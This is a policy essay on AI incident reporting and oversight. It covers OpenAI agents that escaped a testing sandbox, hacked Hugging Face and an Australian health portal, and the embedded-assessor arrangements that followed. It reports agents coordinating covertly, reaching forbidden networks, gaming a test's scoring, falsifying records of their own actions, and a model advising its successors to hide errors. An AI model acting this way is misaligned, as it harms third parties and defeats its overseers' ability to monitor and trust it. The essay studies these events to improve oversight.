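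They also suggest that a regulator could stop a company from releasing products until it shows that its internal models comply. This would give a company that needs revenue from new products a reason to cooperate, but the regulator would still have to discover the violation.

### The case against disclosure

Developers have good reasons to worry about telling regulators more. Their models and methods come from expensive research, and a regulator could leak them, lose them in a security breach or have to release them under a transparency law. Even a figure that looks harmless may help a competitor. If a developer reports that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, a rival may guess that it has a promising new model months before release. The rival might then speed up its own research, so a disclosure meant to improve safety could intensify the race between developers.

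Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted assessors in confidence. Some information could become public after a delay. Kwon and Casper note that banks, drug companies and nuclear operators already share secrets with their regulators under similar protections. This shows that confidential sharing is possible, but those regulators have had decades to build secure offices and hire people who can understand the material.

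Security is a more serious objection. A file on how a company monitors its agents would help a thief, or a misaligned model, work out what the monitoring misses. Both state laws also increase the risk of theft by letting officials share copies of reports with other parts of government. California's list includes the legislature, the governor and the federal government. But keeping the file inside the company does not make it safe. Kwon and Casper point out that competition gives developers a reason to put off expensive security work, even for internal models that foreign governments would like to steal. A regulator could send someone to read the most sensitive material at the company without taking a copy.

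Reporting also takes time and money. The tests that Charnock and colleagues want are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power, and researchers who alter a model several times a day could not report every change. But developers already publish scores on the same tests when they release a model, so a large company should be able to afford to run them every 90 days. A broad definition of deployment would be a bigger problem because it could require paperwork for small, low-risk experiments.

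Charnock and colleagues concede that they cannot remove the risk to a company's reputation. A developer that truthfully reports that its agents work for days without supervision may attract an investigation, while a rival with the same practices and a vaguer report is left alone. Regulators could reduce the advantage of vague reporting by asking every developer the same questions and requiring numerical answers.

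## How authorities learned of OpenAI's agent incidents in 2026

California and the EU already require AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York will from 2027, but developers can report only the incidents they notice. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. About three weeks before the attack, another OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on an Australian government health portal. OpenAI told the government 83 days later, in an email to an inbox for tips from the public.

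### Hugging Face noticed first

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and shut it down on its own, then published a post on 16 July describing more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as any other customer might, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. This detail comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the main source for what happened inside the company.

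On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym but saw no link to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored online, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the agents' storage account. OpenAI told Hugging Face that the two incidents were probably connected, and announced this on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called the exchange about the credentials his favourite detail.

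Hugging Face was an independent source, because OpenAI had no say in what it recorded or published. Hugging Face had the server's name, so it might eventually have identified OpenAI without help. But its records could show only what the agents did, not why. Drawing on Hugging Face's technical account and OpenAI's statements, Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking for answers to their test. Outside researchers who later read the agents' reasoning concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored.

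Most public authorities heard about the attack late. OpenAI did not notice its agents' hacking until well after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A group of states wrote a letter in August, and Alabama then opened an investigation. By then OpenAI and Hugging Face had both published their accounts, so the states began with what the companies had chosen to release.

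### Warnings inside OpenAI

Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on a software server. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym agents, which were again using the server to exchange messages, and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

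On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The next day, responders took it offline after finding that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board in early July, or did not see why it mattered. The staff on call had identified the board eight days before the responders found the compromised server. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The NRC had a similar problem at Davis-Besse, where its inspectors knew about the rust but the staff who knew what rust could mean were at headquarters.

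OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw within a day. Software companies have long had a routine for reporting flaws to each other, and their staff know whom to contact. No comparable routine existed for telling a public authority that a company's agents had taken over one of its servers.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders examine the attack while its own investigation was still under way. Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

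They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI limited the researchers to events between 26 June and 13 July and to seven agreed questions, one of which it had added. It could also remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of these terms. The researchers said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. OpenAI did not sign its agreements with embedded assessors until November, so METR had to settle these terms on 29 July, the day its first visit began.

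At first the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the break-in. This was selected evidence, even if OpenAI had chosen it in good faith. After the researchers pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it included every ExploitGym transcript from the relevant dates that mentioned the main message board.

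To check how complete the new set was, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If agents missing from the set had written a fifth of the messages, about 20 of the 100 would have had no matching transcript. The researchers concluded that the agents in the set had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. IAEA inspectors in Iraq had no such check, because they could sample only from Iraq's own list. But METR's copy of the board also came from OpenAI, which had made it a day after agents regained administrator control of the server. The researchers thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

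The researchers found the material harder to read than to obtain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the researchers gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another described a plainly deceptive act in misleadingly mild terms. The researchers did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

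They could not establish whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had led the agents to behave this way, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The terms also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. They could not run the internal research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June therefore relies almost entirely on the company's own statements.

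Wijk and colleagues also knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions. AISI has a similar reason for caution, but a regulator with a legal right to the transcripts would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### An email to Services Australia

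The Australian government had no independent warning of the breach because its systems had not detected it. Someone had asked OpenAI's agent to research medical spending, and the agent got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The breach happened at about 4 or 5 in the morning on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States), 83 days before the email.

OpenAI's security team had a record of the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The article draws on emails and texts that the government released in November. The Hugging Face attack probably prompted the review. If so, Australia learned of its breach partly because Hugging Face had noticed the attack on its own systems.

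At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about a "security vulnerability". OpenAI said that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. It offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Nobody at the agency saw the email until a routine check of the inbox almost 36 hours later.

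The message then took another week to reach the people who would have to answer for it:

| Date | Who learned of the breach, or what they did |
| --- | --- |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team found the email |
| 15 September | The team confirmed the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact, told Australia's digital intelligence agency and took the portal offline |
| 17 September | The responsible minister's advisers had a briefing |
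| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of it |
| 24 September | The public learned of it |

The AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only after an adviser in the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved the institute. The adviser wanted it involved soon because "we will get asked when they were advised". The official handling the incident had planned to contact the institute the following week, having treated the incident as an ordinary security problem. That was understandable, since the email had arrived through the channel for such problems.

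On 18 September, officials prepared a brief saying there was no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. The wording closely followed OpenAI's email. The agency's staff were still going through its logs, an independent source, to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI said. In the meantime, the minister was mostly relying on OpenAI's account.

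Officials also worried that OpenAI would publish first. One said he would seek an agreement that the company would publish nothing without the government's consent. An affected government has its own interest in controlling the news, so if a company tells only the affected agency, the public may not find out for some time.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach from New York and complained about OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed it. OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers and had taken actions the company did not intend. It repeated that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The review helps explain why OpenAI did not know about the breach until August, but not the 29 days between 12 August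 and the email.

### When the clock starts

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

KQED reported that the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The law covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and KQED says it expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. KQED is probably right, but there is some room for argument because the law firm O'Melveny lists another kind of covered incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. No one has to be hurt, but according to another law firm, Goodwin (2025), the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic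 risk".

Wijk and colleagues found that agents falsified records of some of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. A lawyer for the state could argue that this was deception and that the law's exclusion does not apply, because it covers only tests meant to provoke deception and ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking. OpenAI could answer that the falsified records were small experiments and that the agents were trying to fool the test's scoring. The Medicare breach is even less likely to qualify under the law, because nothing published about it suggests injury or deception.

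New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, but it was not yet in force. Its text largely follows California's, so it would probably have left out the same incidents.

Of the three, the EU's Code of Practice most plausibly covered the Hugging Face attack. It was in force, and OpenAI had signed it. The Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI could still object that the model mainly responsible was a research model it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents involved. The European Commission also had to ask where the incidents had affected the EU.

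If all three sets of rules had covered both incidents, the time allowed for reporting would have started on 20 July for the Hugging Face incident and no later than 12 August for the Medicare incident.

| Rule | Time allowed | Hugging Face report due | Medicare report due | Days from Medicare breach to deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 4 August | 27 August | 69 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 23 July | 15 August | 57 |
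| EU Code of Practice | 5 days | 25 July | 17 August | 59 |

OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, before any of these dates. It wrote to Services Australia at least two weeks after the last of them. A deadline would therefore have helped with the Medicare breach, but only after OpenAI had noticed it. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and 29 more to report it, so even under the 72-hour rule Australia would have remained uninformed for 57 days.

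None of these rules mainly concerns notifying the victim. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a report under SB 53 goes to the state, which shields it from public-records requests and publishes only an anonymised summary once a year. OpenAI could have met California's deadline and still left Services Australia with an open flaw in its portal. A duty to warn the affected organisation would be more useful to the victim, which could then check the company's account against its own records.

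A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI searched billions of past runs and found the Medicare breach. A developer that had deleted its logs or never searched them would have had nothing to report. A law could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep records of what their agents do and search them at fixed intervals.

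It could also count the deadline from when a company has reason to suspect an incident, or require reports of near misses. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that somebody had taken control of a server its agents used. A five-day limit from that date would have required OpenAI to tell a regulator by 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. The regulator would still have needed staff who saw why this was worrying, which OpenAI's own staff had not done. Near misses are also common, so a broad rule could produce hundreds of trivial reports and make the few important ones hard to find.

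### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His complaint alleges that the company told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that nobody has confirmed that each was a cyberattack. The figure also depends on what OpenAI counted as losing control, which could range from an agent reaching a forbidden website to the Hugging Face attack.

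The state brought claims under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and knowingly tested dangerous models without enough safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a statement from Bonta's office that called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's account of the alerts in June and July gives this allegation some support. No court has ruled on it.

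Bonta had opened his investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI, which gave him a legal right to documents that METR could only request. The complaint says the company sent little more than already public material, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

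OpenAI denies that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models had done. He cited technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards, and said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company had identified. Both sides may be partly right about disclosure, since OpenAI has published a great deal about the Hugging Face attack but, according to the state, has not answered detailed questions about the other incidents.

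The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty could reach $200,000 for each of the two OpenAI entities named in the case. The court might instead count violations another way, for instance by how many people read a misleading statement. The court order could matter more than the money, especially if it required OpenAI to keep and hand over records of later incidents.

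OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit. When KQED covered the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed agents escaping their test environments. Meta has since said its systems also hacked into places they should not have. The state would need to know how many runs each company had searched to compare OpenAI's 80 incidents with another developer's two or three.

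## Outside assessors working inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026, the day California sued it, that staff from four outside organisations would examine its models from inside the company. These embedded assessors can study a model while OpenAI is still training it and look at how OpenAI uses it internally. Government testers can rarely do either. But the assessors work under agreements with OpenAI, and the company has a say in what they see, whom they talk to and what they publish. Less than three weeks later, Apollo Research, one of the four, complained publicly that OpenAI had cut its assessment to a fraction of what Apollo had expected.

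### Two earlier trials

METR had already tried part of this with several AI companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which non-public information METR could publish, and METR then wrote the public report.

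METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a company was about to release a model. The exercise could therefore cover a company that keeps its best model for its own research. The approval step weakened the public version because a company could keep out an embarrassing fact, and readers can't account for a fact they don't know about.

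From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to review its system for monitoring agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They were escorted on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose any removals. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

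### The September pledges

The Hugging Face investigation, which overlapped with that review, drew criticism in Washington. In a letter to OpenAI of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and supplied data from only one week. (By the investigators' own account, it was about two and a half weeks.)

Three days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". He was matching a pledge from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed embedded evaluators as a first step towards pacing AI development. On 22 September OpenAI said that outside groups could assess its models during training, but Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that it named no partner and set no terms. The White House accord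 followed a week later, and OpenAI says it agreed there to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

A company could satisfy the accord, as OpenAI describes it, with a fairly shallow assessment. Altman's pledge is harder to satisfy because it sets a standard of comparison. In October METR suggested that this standard could mean access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, including OpenAI's training code. This is a sensible reading, since employees don't see everything either. In its November announcement, OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was retreating from the pledge.

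### What each assessor can examine

OpenAI has supported outside testing of early model versions since GPT-4 and describes that work as open-ended testing of particular capabilities. The new assessments mostly concern alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) and the safeguards around models during training and internal use. The four organisations have quite different arrangements.

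| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use | A notable limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly undermine OpenAI's control of them | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, flagged behaviour | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR's own October proposal |
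| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts | It can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people for four months, or about 500 working days in total if all six work full time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had at most 18 working days between them. Transluce has six weeks from early December and intends to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with broader access, although the details are not final.

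METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, and decide which searches and experiments to try. The company has also preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment of its monitors. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the alignment work would be less extensive than METR's proposal, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

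Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions Transluce works under. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable for people who will handle valuable secrets, and Reuters has reported that AI companies worry about evaluators taking those secrets to rivals. But a company could use the same grounds to reject a critic, whereas the operator of an American nuclear plant doesn't choose its resident inspectors.

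Goodfire is the least like an auditor. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal is some evidence of its independence, but a firm that helps fix a training run is still poorly placed to judge whether the resulting model is safe.

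### Talking to employees

Apollo's assessors can discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised. They may suggest names, and OpenAI says they can ask to add people to the list. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches them, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

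Suppose an engineer who is not on the list notices that a monitor stops recording when a certain tool crashes, and she mentions to an assessor that there is something he should look at. He must then tell OpenAI that she wants to talk. The company may well approve, but she can no longer raise the matter without her employer knowing, and many people would decide not to bother. Boeing's authorised representatives faced a similar obstacle when they had to give their unit a summary of any conversation with the FAA.

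Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She thought only two of the four organisations were allowed to talk to staff. She also objected that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

The Hugging Face attack supports her point about chat, because some OpenAI staff had known about the agents' message board for weeks beforehand. An assessor reading the right channel might have asked about it in time. Full access to staff chat would expose personal matters and unrelated secrets, and people may write less frankly if outsiders are reading. OpenAI could reduce these problems by opening only the channels about training, monitoring and incidents.

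OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The lack of standards is a fair excuse for getting some details wrong, but it is a weaker explanation for why the company promised employee-like access in September and delivered an approved list in November.

### Attestations and redactions

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless it verifies the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an "attestation". If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

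An attestation rule protects both sides from gossip, since an engineer may misremember or describe a plan the company later dropped. But the rule also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that assessors are more likely to get from people than from files. If the engineer in the lift was right about the monitor, Apollo could look for gaps in the records and publish what it found. But if she had said that a manager told her not to worry about it, Apollo would probably need OpenAI to confirm that.

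The right to report a refusal partly removes the doubt Dye described about why a company is silent, because readers would at least know that Apollo had asked about something. But they can infer much less from each refusal if OpenAI refuses constantly, citing confidentiality each time. In an invented example, assessors ask OpenAI to confirm 100 facts, 20 of them damaging. If it declines to confirm 16 of the damaging facts and 8 of the 80 harmless ones, two-thirds of its refusals concern damaging facts. If it instead declines to confirm 40 of the harmless ones, the share falls to 16 in 56, or 29 per cent.

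Assessors should publish how many requests they made and how many the company turned down. Transluce has promised something similar. It can ask OpenAI for more access as its work proceeds, and it will report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may also withhold material from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the data make it look bad. However, damaging evidence is often confidential too.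 For example, a transcript of a model deceiving its grader may also reveal how OpenAI designs its training tasks, so the company could object to publication in good faith and still keep the most persuasive evidence out of the report.

Apollo would at least have the right to tell readers that its conclusion relied on evidence they couldn't see. METR and Redwood did not have that right in their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring. I think this is the clearest improvement in the November terms.

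### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research is looking for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control mechanisms. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities*, which Apollo published in October 2026, sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make before it can safely continue. OpenAI's announcement contains four similar claims, but two are worded more weakly.

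The first claim is that training did not incentivise subversion. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a model can't fix a bug, so it changes the test to make its program pass. If it loses marks for admitting the change but gets full marks for hiding it, training teaches it to hide things, whatever OpenAI intended. Apollo could look for this by comparing the scores of attempts that concealed something with the scores of similar attempts that didn't.

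The terms suit this claim well. UA.News reports that Apollo will get relevant code and data, along with the results of reinforcement learning runs, including rewards and any available reasoning. It will also be able to question intermediate versions of a model. Apollo could give the same tempting task to an early, a middle and a late version and see whether concealment becomes more common. Earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI gives some reason to expect problems. It found that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users.

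OpenAI's version of the second claim is that strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion. In Apollo's October version, such tests should suggest that the model itself has no propensity for subversion. OpenAI's version could be true of a subversive model that recognised every test. A single test that elicited subversion would refute either version, and Apollo will have the tools and computing power to run its own tests. If they elicit none, the strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the tests.

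The third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, will be the hardest for Apollo to support. A single genuine attempt would disprove it, but Apollo would have to find that attempt. If one internal session in 100,000 contained an attempt, assessors would need to check about 300,000 random sessions for a 95 per cent chance of including one. They would have to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, wrote afterwards that the output of such agents was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

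OpenAI's published list of what Apollo gets in the first stage mentions "flagged behaviors" but doesn't specify whether Apollo can also sample unflagged internal sessions. Random sessions matter because if Apollo saw only those flagged by OpenAI's monitors, it could confirm that OpenAI had dealt with the attempts it knew about, but would learn nothing about the ones the monitors had missed.

The fourth claim is that subversive reasoning would be detected, in Apollo's October version, or detectable, in OpenAI's. Staff did detect the agents' message board, yet the test went on. To check either version, Apollo needs examples of subversion found by some other means, so that it can see whether the model's written reasoning revealed them. If random reading turned up ten attempts and the monitors had flagged six, Apollo could estimate that the monitors catch 60 per cent, but with so few cases the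 true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent.

### The December dispute

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) identifies that part as reinforcement learning. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company had intended to give. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while talks were continuing.

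Chen said that the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. The largest run is a reasonable place to start, since it may well produce the most capable model. OpenAI's announcement had described Apollo's work as having two stages, which fits Chen's word "initial". But Meinke was talking about the full scope. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell whether the two sides disagree about the order of the work or its limits.

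If Meinke is right about the limits, Apollo can probably assess the first claim for one run. It can make some progress on the second and fourth. It can't assess the third, because what a model did in training reveals little about what it did later while working for OpenAI's staff. Nightingale concluded in a memo that Apollo had too little access to assess the claims it was meant to assess, and expected that Apollo would have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

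A narrow scope does more damage if the report comes back clean. Take the invented example from the first section, with a 20 per cent prior chance that a system is unsafe and a check that catches 70 per cent of unsafe systems. Suppose the assessors can apply the check to only a fifth of the places where a problem might show up, and that each problem shows up in just one of them. Overall they catch 14 per cent of unsafe systems, so the chance that an unsafe system yields a clean report is 86 per cent:

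P(unsafe, given a clean report) = (0.2 × 0.86) / (0.2 × 0.86 + 0.8) ≈ 17.7 per cent

With full coverage, the figure would be 7 per cent. A regulator that read only "independent assessors found no subversion" could easily assume the lower number.

Apollo could warn readers about this because it had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Kennan lost his access in Moscow when he described its limits. Chen's reaction suggests that Apollo still takes a risk when it uses this right, since it depends on OpenAI's goodwill for any extra access and for future projects.

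Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned beforehand that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions about development. On resources, six people for four months is a serious effort. On access, Apollo said even before Meinke's complaint that the pilot fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). On influence, the terms Transluce published don't require OpenAI to delay or change anything because of a finding.

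### Who receives the full findings

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. The foundation is the nonprofit that controls the company, and Transluce describes the committee as an independent oversight body. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. The committee is therefore the recipient best placed to act on a bad result, but it is part of the organisation being assessed.

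Transluce names no regulator among the recipients. Apollo's announced output is two public reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detection. Officials at AISI, CAISI or the European Commission would apparently see only the same redacted versions as the public.

This matters most for internal-only models. Transluce will have access to at least one, but its public results will cover only released models. If it found that the internal model routinely deceived its users, the committee would learn this, but a regulator reading the public report would not. Kwon and Casper were concerned that regulators might not know which internally deployed models to ask about. In this case, a competent assessor will have examined such a model, but public authorities still won't see the results.

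A regulator with legal powers could ask for the assessors' reports. When the Commission requests information under the AI Act, it has to specify what it wants, which is easier if an assessor has announced that a particular report will exist. California's attorney general, who has already subpoenaed OpenAI, could also try to obtain the reports. CAISI could ask for them but could not compel their disclosure. A simpler arrangement would be to name a regulator in the contract as a confidential recipient, on the same terms as the board committee.

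According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued against government-led oversight because the American government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. The shortage is real, as CAISI's trouble with directors suggests. But officials need less expertise to read a competent assessor's full report and ask the assessor about it than to carry out the assessment themselves. Transluce itself says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of oversight.

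### Anthropic and the claims about slowing down

Outside evaluators have also looked closely at Anthropic, which made its pledge first. In November METR published an assessment of how much the company's use of AI was speeding up its research. NPR reported that the assessment had raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. Few people outside Anthropic could have judged the speedup from its released models, because it depends on how staff work and how fast the research is moving.

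By early December both companies were making claims about the pace of their work that outsiders would struggle to check. Anthropic said it was delaying the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed capability limits that companies could relax as confidence in their safety techniques grew. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* noted that they suggested no way to enforce these limits.

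OpenAI's preferred measure was perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published figures for its own models, and Mowshowitz called this an excellent sign. But the figures came from tests on OpenAI's private code, so nobody outside the company can reproduce them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also accepted that the measure is hard to compare between developers. An embedded assessor could rerun the tests on the same code and confirm the figures without making the code public.

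Someone inside a company could check even more easily whether it has paused training. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, and by December it was unclear to outsiders whether the pause was still in force. An assessor with access to the records of OpenAI's computers could probably find out in an afternoon. OpenAI did not include this check among the tasks it announced for the four organisations, although Goodfire's staff, who are there to monitor training runs, would presumably notice if training had stopped.

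## Employees who report to outsiders

OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the end of September 2026, about six weeks before it announced its embedded assessors. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him he was being fired because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information.

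Assessors need employees to tell them what is missing from the files. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to a public authority or to their own managers, so an employee who reports to a private assessor has little protection.

### What the two sides say

According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, the Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had accused three people of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, which the company did not name.

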